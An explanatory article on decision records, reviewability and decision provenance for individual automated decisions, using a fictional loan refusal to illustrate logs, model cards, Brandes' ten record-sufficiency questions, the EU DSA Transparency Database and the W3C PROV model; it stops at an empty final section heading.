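# Decision provenance and case-level records for reviewing individual automated decisions

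## What a record of one automated decision is

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes, or that a person makes relying on software output. Organisations already use such decisions in welfare, housing, credit, immigration and employment (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, 2021). The definition includes decisions made by people because most of these tools produce a recommendation that an official or a clerk can follow or ignore (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, 2026).

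The person a decision is about, called the affected person, may want to challenge it. A reviewer then has to find out what happened in that case. The reviewer may be an officer of the same organisation, a tribunal, a court, an ombudsman or an auditor, and needs a decision record, which is everything the organisation has kept about that one decision, gathered for review.

Many organisations could not produce a record of a single automated decision. According to *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026), they usually keep the inputs and the outcome, but less often record who applied which rule, to what material, and with what limits. Brandes uses "decision record" narrowly, for a single record of these details that the decider makes when issuing the decision. The wider sense of the term also covers material collated from several stages of the process, which reviewers often have to work from.

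### From data to notice

In a fictional case, Anna Berg asks a bank for a loan of 8,000 euros. The bank's software collects data from the form she filled in, her account history at the bank, and a file from a credit bureau, a company that gathers people's payment histories. It turns this data into features, the measured properties a model can work on, such as monthly income, length of employment and the number of missed payments in the past two years. The features already reflect some human judgment, because someone had to decide what counts as a missed payment and what value the software enters when a field is blank.

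A model trained on past borrowers takes the features and returns a score between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that Berg will fail to repay. Hers is 0.64. The bank refuses applicants who score above its threshold of 0.60. A lender may also apply fixed rules, such as refusing any 17-year-old regardless of score. A credit officer then sees the word "refuse" on a screen and presses a button to confirm. That evening the bank sends Berg a letter giving her payment history and income as the grounds.

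Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, put the middle of this path into a formula. With 1 standing for refusal and 0 for approval, the bank's actual decision is

d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, and 0 otherwise,

where x̃ is the set of feature values that the bank holds, p̂ is the trained model and τ is the threshold. Against this they set the decision that the bank should have reached by its own standards: d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, and 0 otherwise. That version uses Berg's true feature values, x, and the true probability, p, that someone with those features defaults. The two decisions can come apart because the data are wrong (x̃ differs from x) or because the model is (p̂ differs from p). The threshold is the same in both, because it is a choice and not an estimate. It fixes how much risk of a wrong decision the bank will accept,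 and Freiesleben and colleagues treat setting it as an ethical matter.

The error in Berg's case was in the data. The credit bureau sent the file of another woman with the same name, who had missed the two payments. With the correct file, Berg would have scored 0.35 and got the loan. Freiesleben and colleagues list a namesake's records among the errors that can enter the data, along with outdated employment status and duplicate entries in a credit history. They add that the applicant often cannot see such errors, since she typically knows only the values she entered herself.

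### What the bank might have on file

Suppose Berg complains, and the bank hands over whatever it has. How far she gets depends on what sort of material that is.

The record is most likely to be a log. NIST, the US standards agency, defines a log as a record of the events occurring within an organisation's systems and networks. Here it means a time-ordered list of events that a system writes as it runs, whichever decision they belong to. Berg's refusal might take up four lines among many thousands: a request to the credit bureau, marked "completed successfully"; a call to the scoring service; a returned value of 0.64; and a click on "confirm" by user 317, nine seconds after the case opened. The timing of the click is useful, but "completed successfully" means only that a file arrived. The log doesn't show whose file it was unless someone designed it to, and it doesn't show why the threshold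 was 0.60.

*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes passive recording, which happens automatically, from active recording, in which a person enters something the machine cannot pick up, typically the reasons for an action. Logs are mostly passive recording. If user 317 had doubts about the case, or had none because a queue left little time to consider it, only active recording would preserve that.

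A decision record for Berg would hold the relevant log lines, along with the feature values used and where each came from, the bureau's file with the date of birth on it, the model version, the score, the threshold, what the officer saw and did, and the text of the letter. Tracing each value to its origin is the subject of decision provenance, the record of the data, processing steps and people that led to a decision and of what followed from it. Cobbe and colleagues list similar items to record when a system is used, including inputs and outputs, how the system presents information to its users, manual data entry, time stamps, versions and any exceptional occurrences. They insist that such records capture what actually happened. A procedure manual that requires officers to check the applicant's identity is not evidence that user 317 did so, and in many organisations daily practice drifts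 from the manual.

With this record, Berg needs about a minute to see that the date of birth is not hers. She could not work out from it whether the bank has done the same to other people, or whether the model is harder on some groups than on others, because one case cannot settle questions about many decisions.

Documentation of a system is not a record of a decision, though organisations sometimes offer it when somebody asks about a case. The best-known form is the model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed it as a one- to two-page document to accompany a trained model. It covers the model's version and type, its intended uses, its decision thresholds, the data used to evaluate it, and its performance for separate groups, for example by age and sex together. Berg might learn from a card for the bank's model that the threshold is 0.60 and that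 the model wrongly flags 12 per cent of applicants under 30. She would learn nothing about her own case, because the card was written before she applied.

Mitchell and colleagues hoped that people affected by a model would use model cards to pursue remedies. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) reports a concern that the format may suit practitioners and regulators better than those people. *EvalCards* (2025) points out that the original guidance predates today's general-purpose models and has no dedicated structure for safety evaluations.

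Governments publish system documentation too. Since 2025 British central government departments have had to use a standard template to report their algorithmic tools, and the OECD's *Designing transparency for government AI* (2026) counts 125 published records. Each record describes a tool, its purpose and its effect on decisions. A claimant whose benefit has stopped can usefully learn from a record that a tool exists and roughly what it is for, but the record does not contain the facts of the claim.

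An audit of a whole system examines whether a decision process works as it should across many cases. The organisation or a regulator may run it. An auditor of the bank might sample 2,000 applications and find that the credit bureau had sent the wrong person's file in five. That finding would make Berg's story believable, but it would not establish that she is one of the five, and an auditor who drew a different sample might find no errors.

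### What an explanation of the model can miss

Tajouri and colleagues define an explanation as an account of the characteristics of the process that actually led to the decision. Most technical tools called explanations cover only the part of that process from the features to the score. One of them, SHAP, splits a score into a starting value and a contribution from each feature. Berg's score of 0.64, for example, might be split into a starting value of 0.30, plus 0.25 for the missed payments, plus 0.12 for income, minus 0.03 for a stable job. A counterfactual explanation would instead name a change that would have reversed the outcome, such as having no missed payments.

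Both describe the model accurately, and both assume that Berg missed two payments. She can at least recognise that this is false. If the bureau had supplied a composite figure instead, such as "external risk band 4", an accurate explanation would have named the band as the main cause, and she could not have known that it belonged to someone else.

Suppose instead that the credit file is the right one and the score really is 0.64, but in March the bank's credit committee raised the threshold for small loans to 0.65 and nobody changed the setting in the software. Under the bank's policy, Berg should have had her loan. An explanation of the score cannot reveal this, because the score is correct. Or suppose that the policy lets officers approve borderline cases after a telephone call, but user 317 believed the software's answer was final. Here too, the model did what its developers intended.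 Cobbe and colleagues point out that problems often originate outside the model, in the purposes for which people use it, in improper assumptions and in the organisation around it.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that standard explanations give weak grounds for overturning a decision even when the model is at fault. An applicant might learn, for instance, that asking for a larger loan would have raised her chance of approval, and conclude from common sense that the model is mistaken. They prove, for three widely used explanation methods and under stated conditions, that if common sense is right, the model errs somewhere near her feature values. But most models err somewhere, and the decision about her may still be correct. Proof that a feature value was wrong, and that the true value would have changed the outcome, gives much stronger grounds, provided the decision maker stands by its model.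 This is evidence about the data, and it comes from a record of the inputs.

A fuller explanation, covering the bureau's file, the threshold setting and the officer's nine seconds, would have revealed all of these errors, and the definition that Tajouri and colleagues give is broad enough to include it. But nobody can compute it from the model afterwards. Someone has to write it from records of the other steps, if those exist.

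### How the decision came about and why it was justified

Even with a complete account of how she came to be refused, Berg can still ask why a bank should refuse people at 0.60. She would then be asking for a justification, which gives reasons meant to show that the decision was acceptable. Tajouri and colleagues use a loan to illustrate how this differs from an explanation. "Your income is below the threshold" is an explanation. A justification would add that the credit policy exists to keep borrowers out of debts they cannot afford, that the threshold draws on statistical models and regulatory guidelines, and that applicants near it can ask for another assessment. Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that affected people want both, and that explanation tools have so far mostly supplied explanations.

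Scholars disagree about what makes something a justification. According to Tajouri and colleagues, Henin and Le Métayer require it to appeal to a standard outside the system, such as a legal or ethical norm. Tajouri and colleagues drop that condition and focus on whether the recipient could reasonably accept the reasons offered. Their definition fits the way people argue about decisions, but they acknowledge the danger that a persuasive reason may not be the one that produced the decision. In their example, a company rejects every job applicant from outside an affluent district and says it wants to support the local economy, but the address may be serving as a proxy for wealth or ethnicity.

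A record made at the time of the decision gives some protection against this, because a reviewer can compare the reason offered with the rule the software applied. Courts had the same concern before software existed. In a 2020 ruling that Brandes cites, the US Supreme Court held that an agency that gave its determinative reason at the time may elaborate on it later but may not provide new reasons.

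The two questions can also have opposite answers. The bank may have an excellent case for 0.60 and still have refused the wrong Anna Berg, or it may have processed her file without error under an indefensible policy.

### Accountability as a relation

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), the standard account, defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum. The forum may question the actor and judge its conduct, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be an official or an organisation, and the forum can be a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist.

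In Berg's case the bank is the actor and a financial ombudsman might be the forum. The bank first informs the ombudsman of what it did. The ombudsman then questions whether the information is adequate and the conduct legitimate, and finally may pass judgement. Bovens uses the word "consequences" rather than "sanctions" partly because many ombudsmen obtain redress without being able to formally punish anyone. He still considers the possibility of consequences essential, because without it the actor is only providing information.

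By this definition, transparency helps accountability but is not the same thing. A bank that publishes a model card has made information public, but no particular forum has to examine it and the bank does not have to answer anyone's questions. Cobbe and colleagues, who build on Bovens, warn that too much information, or information in the wrong form, can hide a process just as too little can. What a regulator needs to check compliance may be of no use to Berg. Cobbe and colleagues propose reviewability, which requires records that let outsiders examine both single decisions and the whole process. Brandes asks when one true record is sufficient for a reader to explain, bound, re-derive and challenge a decision.

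Some organisations hide their processes on purpose, usually for commercial reasons. Cobbe and colleagues describe another cause, unwitting opacity, in which the people who design and run a system do not think to record its organisational side, perhaps because they do not know that anyone will need it. The bank that never noted whose credit file it had used, or who was supposed to change the threshold in March, may have had nothing to conceal, but it still cannot answer the ombudsman's questions.

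## What a reader must be able to do with the record

Anna Berg's bank has to decide what to keep before it knows what an ombudsman will ask for, which could be almost anything. There are two worked-out proposals for making that choice. Reviewability is a method for deciding what to record across the whole life of a decision process. Record sufficiency is a test that a reader can apply to one finished record.

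### Reviewability

Cobbe and colleagues took their model from English administrative law, under which courts supervise public bodies. A judge reviewing an official's decision asks whether the official considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, relied on accurate facts, avoided even the appearance of bias, and did not hand the decision over entirely to someone else. The judge doesn't usually ask whether the decision was right. English law imposes no general duty to give reasons, so judges mostly assess how the decision was made.

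Judges do all this without direct access to an official's thoughts, and a reviewer can often do it without examining a model's internal workings. To find out whether the bank took something irrelevant into account, a reviewer can check which features the developers chose, what data they trained the model on, what the bank entered for Berg, and which output the officer relied on. Cobbe and colleagues borrow only the view of a decision as a process that starts early and has effects afterwards, and don't argue that a bank owes its customers the duties of a ministry.

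They divide that process into four stages:

- **Commissioning:** defining the problem, assessing the likely impact, and procuring software, data or services.
- **Model building:** collecting data, preparing it, and training and testing the model.
- **Decision-making:** deploying the system, using it, and dealing with the consequences, including how the organisation tells the person.
- **Investigation:** audits, and disclosures to outsiders.

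At each step, the organisation should work out who may have to account to whom and choose its records accordingly. For example, a reviewer needs both the committee's minute raising the threshold and a record of the setting used on Berg's application to spot a mismatch, and these would come from different steps.

Cobbe and colleagues set four tests for the information. It should be relevant to the particular accountability relationship; accurate, which for them includes being complete and representative; proportionate, with no more detail than the review is likely to require; and comprehensible to the people who will receive it. For the use of the system, accuracy means recording what happened, even where it differs from what the manual prescribes.

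Records should be proportionate, because storing everything is expensive and detailed records about vulnerable people can leak or attract the interest of the police. Recording too little is also risky, because a partial record that reveals one fault may lead a reviewer to look for the cause in the wrong place.

All four tests call for judgement, and the organisation under review makes that judgement itself. Cobbe and colleagues prescribe no format and leave that to later guidance. A bank could honestly conclude that nobody would need to know where each feature value came from, and Berg could not point to a list of required items that included it.

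### Four uses and ten questions

Brandes calls a record sufficient if it describes the decision truthfully and lets a reader do four things with no other material than the record itself and whatever it cites: explain why the outcome came about, bound it by working out what people may rely on it for, re-derive it or see exactly why that is impossible, and challenge it.

Ten questions follow from these uses. Brandes justifies each question with a removal test, leaving it blank in a record that answers the other nine and checking which uses a reader can no longer perform. A question belongs on the list if the reader can't perform at least one use without it. The table applies the questions to Berg's loan.

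| Question | Uses that fail without an answer | Berg's refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What did someone assert, and who? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | The scoring software recommended refusing her |
| 2. Why was the matter not already settled? | Explain, bound | Whether she will repay is a prediction |
| 3. What material did the decider use? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | Her form, her account history, the bureau's file |
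| 4. Who or what decided? | Explain, challenge | User 317, following the software |
| 5. Which rule applied, and how? | Explain, re-derive, challenge | Refuse above 0.60; she scored 0.64 |
| 6. What status resulted, where and for how long? | All four | Refusal of this one application |
| 7. What does the status not establish? | Bound | That other lenders should refuse her |
| 8. What must stay true for it to hold? | Bound, challenge | The credit file is hers; the threshold is current policy |
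| 9. Can a reader re-derive it, and which parts not? | Re-derive | The score, yes; the officer's judgement, no |
| 10. On what grounds and where can someone challenge it? | Challenge | Wrong data or wrong threshold; the complaints office |

The seventh question guards against a common misreading. Someone who later sees the refusal may take it as proof that Berg doesn't pay her debts, when the bank found only that a score was above a cutoff.

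Brandes wants all of this in a single record. That is easier to read and check than material collated from several stages, but it covers less. The bank could answer all ten questions about Berg in full and still have chosen 0.60 on the basis of a poor study, which only the records of commissioning and model building would reveal. The examples in *Record Sufficiency* concern a label in a dataset, an image for an advertising campaign and a change in a clinical-trial registry, so applying the ten questions to decisions about people, such as those on loans and benefits, extends the proposal beyond its tested cases.

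### What a format check can catch

An organisation that adopts a list like this will want software to check that its records comply. How much such a check is worth depends on a distinction that Brandes draws between four properties:

- **Conformance:** the required fields are present and filled in, and they agree with one another. A program can decide this.
- **Adequacy:** the answers are specific enough for the four uses. This takes a reader.
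- **Fidelity:** what the record states about the decision is true. Establishing this takes evidence from outside the record, such as a log that the decider did not write.
- **Merits:** the decision was right.

A sufficient record must be adequate and faithful, but the decision it records need not be right. A sufficient record of a wrong decision is valuable because it lets a reviewer find the error.

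To show the limits of conformance, Brandes used a template for decision records from earlier work. The template is a JSON Schema, so a program can automatically check whether a record conforms to it. Brandes wrote three synthetic records that conformed and made 164 variants, each with a single defect. Validation rejected all 51 variants that lacked a required section or identifier, but none of the other 113. Three further checks caught the rest: 60 with an emptied answer, 23 without a field that their subject area requires, and 30 with a contradiction between parts, such as a record date ninety days after the decision.

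These figures are not detection rates. Brandes designed the checks and the defects together, so the pattern follows from the design, and a different mix of defects would have given different totals.

The individual failures are more informative. The template accepted a record with all 19 answer fields empty and another that had been deliberately falsified. Five example records supplied with it also passed every check, even though two of them, one about a disputed label and one about admitting a piece of software, gave the same route for challenging the decision, word for word.

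In another constructed case, a rule treated a change to a trial's main outcome as material if it came after enrolment had begun. The record dated the change before the start of the trial but gave the result as "material", and no check detected the error. A person who applied the stated rule to the stated dates would find the mistake, and the record also said where to send an objection. Brandes ran no study with real readers, so it is unknown whether they would do this.

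### Reasons given at the time

Brandes counts timing as part of fidelity. The record should contain the grounds on which the decider acted, which in practice means writing it when issuing the decision. A record written later may be accurate, but a reader cannot distinguish it from a rationalisation. Software can flag a record created more than, say, 24 hours after the decision, although somebody also entered the creation date and it could be wrong.

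In its 2020 ruling against new reasons, the US Supreme Court restated a 1943 rule for human officials that a court must judge an agency's order on the grounds disclosed in the agency's own record. The Court said the rule keeps agencies accountable and spares litigants from having to answer reasons that keep changing. If the original explanation is too thin to review, the remedy is to obtain a fuller one from the agency. The EU's Court of Justice treats inadequate reasons as a separate defect, whether or not the decision was lawful in substance.

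The leading English case is *Regina v Westminster City Council Ex Parte Ermakov*, from 1995. An applicant who had moved from Greece asked Westminster council for emergency housing. The council sent requests for corroboration to Greece, received no reply and refused the application. It later said in an affidavit that the "true" reason was instead that the applicant had accommodation available in Greece. The Court of Appeal held that the council could not change its reasons after the decision.

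UK Human Rights Blog's *When a decision-maker gives retro-reasons* (2013) describes the rule as one side of a deal. Courts in these cases rarely hear witnesses, so the authority's version of the facts generally prevails. In return, the authority has to stand by the formal record of its decision.

The rule does allow some later evidence. 11KBW, a London barristers' chambers, reproduces a judgment under which an authority may clarify its recorded reasons and, in exceptional cases, correct them, for example where someone made a transcription error or accidentally left out a word. The rule also doesn't guarantee a different outcome. UK Human Rights Blog describes a dispute over a development in which the council took its decision again, this time with the right reasons, before the case had finished in the Court of Appeal. The parish that had objected could not challenge the second decision.

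### A record written after a complaint

In a case against the social network X, an automated system acted first and the company gave its reasons later. In October 2023 Danny Mekić, a legal academic in Amsterdam, shared a news report about criticism of an EU proposal to scan private chats for child abuse material. X restricted his account, and his posts disappeared from search results and from the timelines of people who did not follow him. He learned of this from other users. Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, knew of no earlier ruling on shadow banning, which means making a user less visible without telling them.

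Mekić wrote to X on 13 October and again two days later, and got a standard acknowledgement. He went to court on 24 October. X's representative did not tell him which post had prompted the restriction until 12 January 2024, when he also learned that a further check had found no breach of X's rules. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, which reports on media law, X explained that it had wrongly associated the post with child sexual exploitation.

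Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a hosting service that restricts someone's content to give that person a clear and specific statement of reasons. The Court of Amsterdam (2024) found that X had breached this duty. X's October reply did not reveal that a restriction existed. X could not prove that its November message had arrived, and the court considered that message far too general in any case. The January letter omitted the extent of the restriction and the ways to contest it.

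Yet the court refused to formally declare that X had broken Article 17, because Mekić now knew why X had restricted him. It also refused to order a proper statement of reasons, because he already had the necessary information and, having sued, did not need to be told of his right to do so. The court did declare a breach of contract, order X to provide a proper contact point, and award him $1.87 in damages.

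Mekić thus lost part of his claim because the explanation came late. The English rule would not have helped him directly, since X is a company and had given no earlier reason for the new one to contradict. But the letter has the weakness that rule is meant to address. X's representative wrote it three months after the event, during a lawsuit, and a reader can't tell from it whether that post triggered the restriction or somebody picked it out afterwards as the most likely cause. X could have settled this by storing the post's identifier and the rule it matched when its system acted. If it did, that October record was the useful evidence, and the letter only summarized it.

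### Statements of reasons by the billion

Under Article 17, X should have sent Mekić a statement of reasons. Such a statement must describe the restriction, its duration and territory, the facts relied on, any use of automated means, the legal or contractual ground and why the content falls under it, and the available remedies. It must be specific enough for the recipient to use those remedies.

Online platforms must also submit their statements, without personal data, to a public Transparency Database that the European Commission launched in September 2023. On 17 February 2024, according to *Automated Transparency* (2024), the duty extended to all online platforms in the EU that moderate content. By 16 November 2026 the database listed more than 4.7 billion statements. *Trading nuance for scale* analysed 439 million of them, from eight very large platforms, and found that the platforms had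 enforced the vast majority of the decisions automatically.

Brandes checked this format, which other people had designed for another purpose, against the ten questions. Its 35 fields can hold full answers to the four questions about the material, the decider, the rule and the resulting status, and partial answers to two others. It has no field for why the matter was unsettled, what the restriction depends on, whether anyone can re-derive it, or how to challenge it. Only the public copy lacks information about challenges, because the law requires the statement sent to the user to include information about remedies. One decision can therefore have two records, and researchers see the less detailed one.

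Brandes then drew 25 real statements from 25 platforms, in an order fixed by a seeded shuffle. A language model graded them and Brandes checked the grades. All 25 identified the decider and the restriction. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule, although the format has a field for this. A stricter reading of the grading rule raises that number to 24. In the clearest statement, a platform explained that it had removed a browser extension for requesting two named permissions the extension didn't use. In another, the required field for the facts contained only the word "VIDE", French for "empty".

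The sample is too small to estimate rates for the database. Twenty-three of the statements come from a single day, and no independent human coded them. The stricter interpretation emerged only after the grading rules were set and some of the statements had been read.

Much larger studies have similar findings, at least on how little platforms add to the required minimum. Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026), in *When Transparency Falls Short*, examined 1.58 billion statements that the eight largest social media platforms in the EU submitted for March to October 2024. All eight filled in the required fields, but Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and LinkedIn never used the optional ones. On average, platforms put 42.68 per cent of statements in a vague category called "scope of platform service" during the database's first hundred days, and 41.04 per cent a year later.

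Some entries cannot be right. On one day in May 2024 TikTok submitted more than 12,000 statements, about 0.1 per cent of its total for the day, in which the moderation came before the content was published. X reported that nearly all its decisions were manual and that it made them with no delay, a combination Tessa and colleagues consider implausible. The researchers did, however, connect a burst of comments that LinkedIn acted against in September 2024 to election misinformation, because LinkedIn had used the specific category for harm to civic discourse or elections. For the peaks on other platforms, the entries were too vague to support such a connection.

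Groesch, Birrer and colleagues (2025), in *Big data, small answers*, partly blame the database's design, which they say lacks data needed for scrutiny. The Commission has since tried to improve matters by standardising, from July 2025, the periodic reports that platforms publish alongside the database and adjusting the database's categories to match. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, checked the results for the second half of that year, using 630 million statements. All eight platforms still had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness, and some gave conflicting information in their reports and in the database.

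### Whether one list can fit every decision

*Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that adding compulsory fields to the form would be enough. A social network, a shop and an encyclopedia must all classify their decisions under the same 17 categories, of which 14 name a kind of harm and three are catch-alls. None of the 14 fits a decision to suspend a seller who has failed an identity check. The catch-all for other breaches of a platform's terms has sub-categories for nudity and age restrictions that overlap with the specific categories, so a platform can often choose between two accurate labels.

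They also had a language model match the categories to 447 policy documents from 31 services. In Wikipedia's documents, the model found rules corresponding to only two of the 14 categories. This is weaker evidence than the overlap, which anyone can see in the published format, because one human annotator agreed with under a third of the categories the model assigned in a test sample of 75 passages. Still, some vague reporting that looks like evasion may occur because the form offers platforms no better choice.

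The misfit here comes from using a fixed list of answers. Brandes fixes only the questions, and "who decided?" applies to both a shop and an encyclopedia. Some of the ten questions apply less widely. If a website rejects a photograph because it is blurred, there is little to say about what must stay true for the rejection to hold. An organisation that has to write something will write filler, as the identical routes of challenge in Brandes's own examples and the "VIDE" entry suggest.

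Brandes exempts cases in which nothing was unsettled, for which an ordinary event log is enough. That exemption looks too wide for decisions about people. A rule that refuses every 17-year-old requires no judgement, but an applicant whose date of birth the bank has mistyped needs to see the input, the rule and how to challenge the decision as much as Berg does.

Under reviewability, the organisation chooses its records to suit the setting, which avoids filler but gives outsiders no fixed minimum to insist on. For the database, Ranucci and colleagues suggest a middle course of keeping a common core, adding categories for each type of service, and requiring platforms to state what kind of rule they enforced. The template that Brandes tested is similar, with seven or eight extra required fields for each subject area.

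For automated decisions about people, the core fields, which must always be answered, could be the material used, who or what made the decision, the rule applied, the outcome and how to challenge it. Other fields could be marked "does not apply" if the organisation explains why. The choice of core fields matters most where volumes are high, because software will fill them in and a question that doesn't fit will get the same stock answer millions of times.

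## Decision provenance: linking data, steps and people

Berg's bank could accurately record the material it used as "credit bureau file", but that wouldn't help her find the mistake. She needs to know which file the bank used, how the bank got it, what the software produced from it and who acted on the result. This information is spread across several systems, one of which belongs to another company. Decision provenance is a proposal for linking it.

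Decision provenance grew out of data provenance, the practice of recording where data came from, where it went and how it was processed. Scientists keep such records so that others can repeat a computation. Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018), in *Decision Provenance*, extended the practice to accountability for automated decisions. Their version covers the chain of inputs to a decision, the nature of the decision, and its consequences.

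They had in mind systems made up of other systems, often with different owners. In their example, sensor data feeds a predictive model, which stores its inferences in a database. Another process queries the database and passes the result to a second model, which triggers an action. A faulty sensor can cause disruption at the end of this chain, and an investigator who examined only the last model would not find the cause. People usually lose track of data once it crosses a boundary between programs or organisations.

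Suppose the bank shares its refusals with a sister company that issues credit cards, and in June that company cuts Berg's card limit from 3,000 euros to 1,000 because of her refusal. If the bank corrects the loan decision, her limit stays at 1,000 unless someone can trace the refusal to the card company's decision.

Singh and colleagues expect provenance to guide an investigation, not to replace the study of models. An auditor would use the chain to find the component and the organisation behind a problem, then examine that component in detail. The same information can prevent errors while a system runs, for example by stopping it from processing data past an expiry date. A bank could block any credit file whose date of birth differs from the one on the application form, which would have spared Berg the refusal. The paper presents a concept and a research agenda, and reports no working system.

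### The W3C model

Organisations need a common way of writing their records in order to connect them. Singh and colleagues point to PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). *PROV-DM* (W3C, 2013) defines the standard's data model, which has three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a score or a letter. An activity occurs over a period of time and acts on entities, for instance by using or producing them. An agent bears some form of responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity, and can be a person, an organisation or running software.

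Because an entity has "fixed aspects", a thing that changes can be recorded as more than one entity. In W3C's example, a car in Boston and the same car in Cambridge can be two entities, and the drive between them uses the first and generates the second. Likewise, the credit file the bank received in May and the corrected file it received in June are two entities. A graph that treated them as one would not show which version the software had used.

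Relations connect the three types. They have past-tense names because they describe only what has already happened.

| Relation | Meaning | In Berg's case |
|---|---|---|
| used | An activity began to use an entity | Building the features used the bureau's file |
| wasGeneratedBy | An activity finished producing an entity | Scoring produced the score of 0.64 |
| wasDerivedFrom | One entity came from another by transformation, updating or construction | The features came partly from the bureau's file |
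| wasAssociatedWith | An agent had a role in an activity | User 317 had a role in the review |
| wasAttributedTo | An agent bears some responsibility for an entity's existence | The bureau supplied the file |
| actedOnBehalfOf | An agent acted for another, which keeps some responsibility | User 317 acted for the bank |

An association can also include a plan, the set of steps the agent meant to follow. A credit policy or a trained model can be a plan.

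### Berg's refusal as a graph

In a simplified form of W3C's notation, the path from the credit file to the refusal looks like this:

```
entity(form,       [dateOfBirth="1991-04-02", amount="8000"])
entity(bureauFile, [fileNumber="5590", dateOfBirth="1968-11-17",
                    missedPayments="2"])
entity(score,      [value="0.64"])
entity(setting12,  [threshold="0.60"])
wasAttributedTo(bureauFile, creditBureau)

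used(buildFeatures, form)
used(buildFeatures, accountHistory)
used(buildFeatures, bureauFile)
wasGeneratedBy(features, buildFeatures)
wasDerivedFrom(features, bureauFile)

used(scoreCase, features)
wasAssociatedWith(scoreCase, scoringService, model3.2)
wasGeneratedBy(score, scoreCase)

used(applyThreshold, score)
used(applyThreshold, setting12)
wasGeneratedBy(recommendation, applyThreshold)

used(review, recommendation)
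wasAssociatedWith(review, user317)
actedOnBehalfOf(user317, bank)
wasGeneratedBy(decision, review)
```

The entities, activities and agents are the points of the graph, and each relation is an arrow between two of them. A reviewer starts at the decision and works backwards. The decision came from a review, which used a recommendation. The recommendation came from comparing the score of 0.64 with the threshold of 0.60, and the score came from features that the software derived partly from file 5590. The credit bureau supplied that file, and the date of birth in it does not match the one on Berg's form.

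The reviewer can see the mismatch only because someone decided to store the date of birth. Without it, a graph with the same arrows would still be accurate but would not help her.

Reviewers also need to interpret missing arrows carefully. No statement links the review to the bureau's file. If the bank's case system records every document an officer opens, user 317 confirmed the refusal without opening the file. If the system doesn't record this, a reviewer can't tell whether user 317 opened it.

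W3C adds two cautions. First, an activity may use an entity without the result deriving from it, as when a painter mixes paint that never reaches the canvas. The bank's software read Berg's account history, but if it then took her income from the form, the history may not have affected her features. PROV doesn't specify when a derivation exists, so whoever designs the recording has to decide. Second, PROV doesn't specify how much responsibility each agent bears. In W3C's example, a student acts for a supervisor, who acts for a department chair, who acts for a university, and all of them are responsible in some way. Berg's graph likewise names a bureau, a bank and an officer without showing who is to blame.

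### Tracing the threshold to its purpose

The graph stops at a setting with the value 0.60. *Outlining Traceability* (Kroll, 2021) sets a standard that would take a reviewer further back. Traceability in this sense means establishing how a system worked, how people created it and for what purpose, in a way that explains why it behaves as it does. Kroll drew a set of requirements for software from AI principles and policy documents from around the world, and found gaps between those requirements and the tools and procedures available to practitioners.

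PROV can express much of what Kroll asks for, because a setting or a plan is an entity and can have its own provenance. Suppose the bank's credit committee chose the threshold of 0.60 after a study of 14,000 past loans, in which interest did not cover the losses on borrowers who scored above that value. The bank would add the study, the committee's minute and the software change to the provenance record, each with its date and the people responsible. A reviewer could then follow the record from Berg's refusal to the purpose of the threshold.

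Other definitions of traceability are less demanding. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as the ability to reconstruct which artefacts, configurations and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given time. The software engineering standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207 defines it only as the extent to which someone can establish relationships between items such as requirements and tests. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) compares this with a more demanding definition, under which each element of a product establishes its reason for existing. It argues that a traced record provides no way to judge whether an element has done so. Even if the bank's study covered mortgages and Berg wanted a small personal loan, the chain from her refusal to the study would look just as complete.

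### Why the records are scattered

Few organisations record a graph like Berg's as they work. Each of their systems logs its own part in its own format. Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, calls this the Fragmented Trace Problem. Machine-learning tools record details of the model run, rule engines record which rules they evaluated, and monitoring software records the health of services and the movement of data. Laws and governance standards prescribe what an organisation should record, but do not supply a data format that would join these logs. The officer's actions are usually recorded separately, in case-management software.

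Berg's bank might hold these four entries:

| System | Its own identifier | Entry on 12 May |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring software | request 9f2c | 14:01:52, bureau file 5590 received, "completed successfully" |
| Model server | run 88104 | 14:01:55, model 3.2, score 0.64 |
| Rule engine | evaluation 4417 | 14:01:55, rule version 12, result "refuse" |
| Case system | case 7731 | 14:02:19, user 317 clicked "confirm" |

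Nothing in the entries shows that they concern the same person. Suppose the bank scores 40 applications a minute and the two systems' clocks may differ by three seconds. A reviewer trying to match the entries by time would have to search three seconds on either side, and would find about four scores, only one of which is Berg's.

A shared identifier can link these records. When her application arrives, the bank creates one, D-20417, and each system records it next to its own identifier. A search for D-20417 then returns all four entries. This is harder if the bank bought the systems from different suppliers, because a product may have no field for the shared identifier, and the search would then miss its entry.

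The link between model and rules is especially weak. In a companion paper, *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026), Solozobov describes a payment that scores 0.72, below the review threshold of 0.75, so it goes through and later turns out to be fraudulent. An investigator needs the score and the threshold together to examine whether the model scored the payment correctly and whether 0.75 suited that type of payment. But different subsystems may log the two and keep them for different lengths of time, so one may be gone by the time of the investigation.

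Singh and colleagues distinguish between disclosed and observed provenance. For disclosed provenance, programmers write the recording into an application. They can focus on what matters, but they capture only what they thought of in advance. For observed provenance, the operating system or another platform records data flows from outside the application. This is less likely to miss something, but it can produce enormous amounts of data and doesn't cover what happens outside the platform. Neither method records what an officer was thinking unless the officer enters it, so Singh and colleagues expect most organisations to need a combination.

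### One record for one decision

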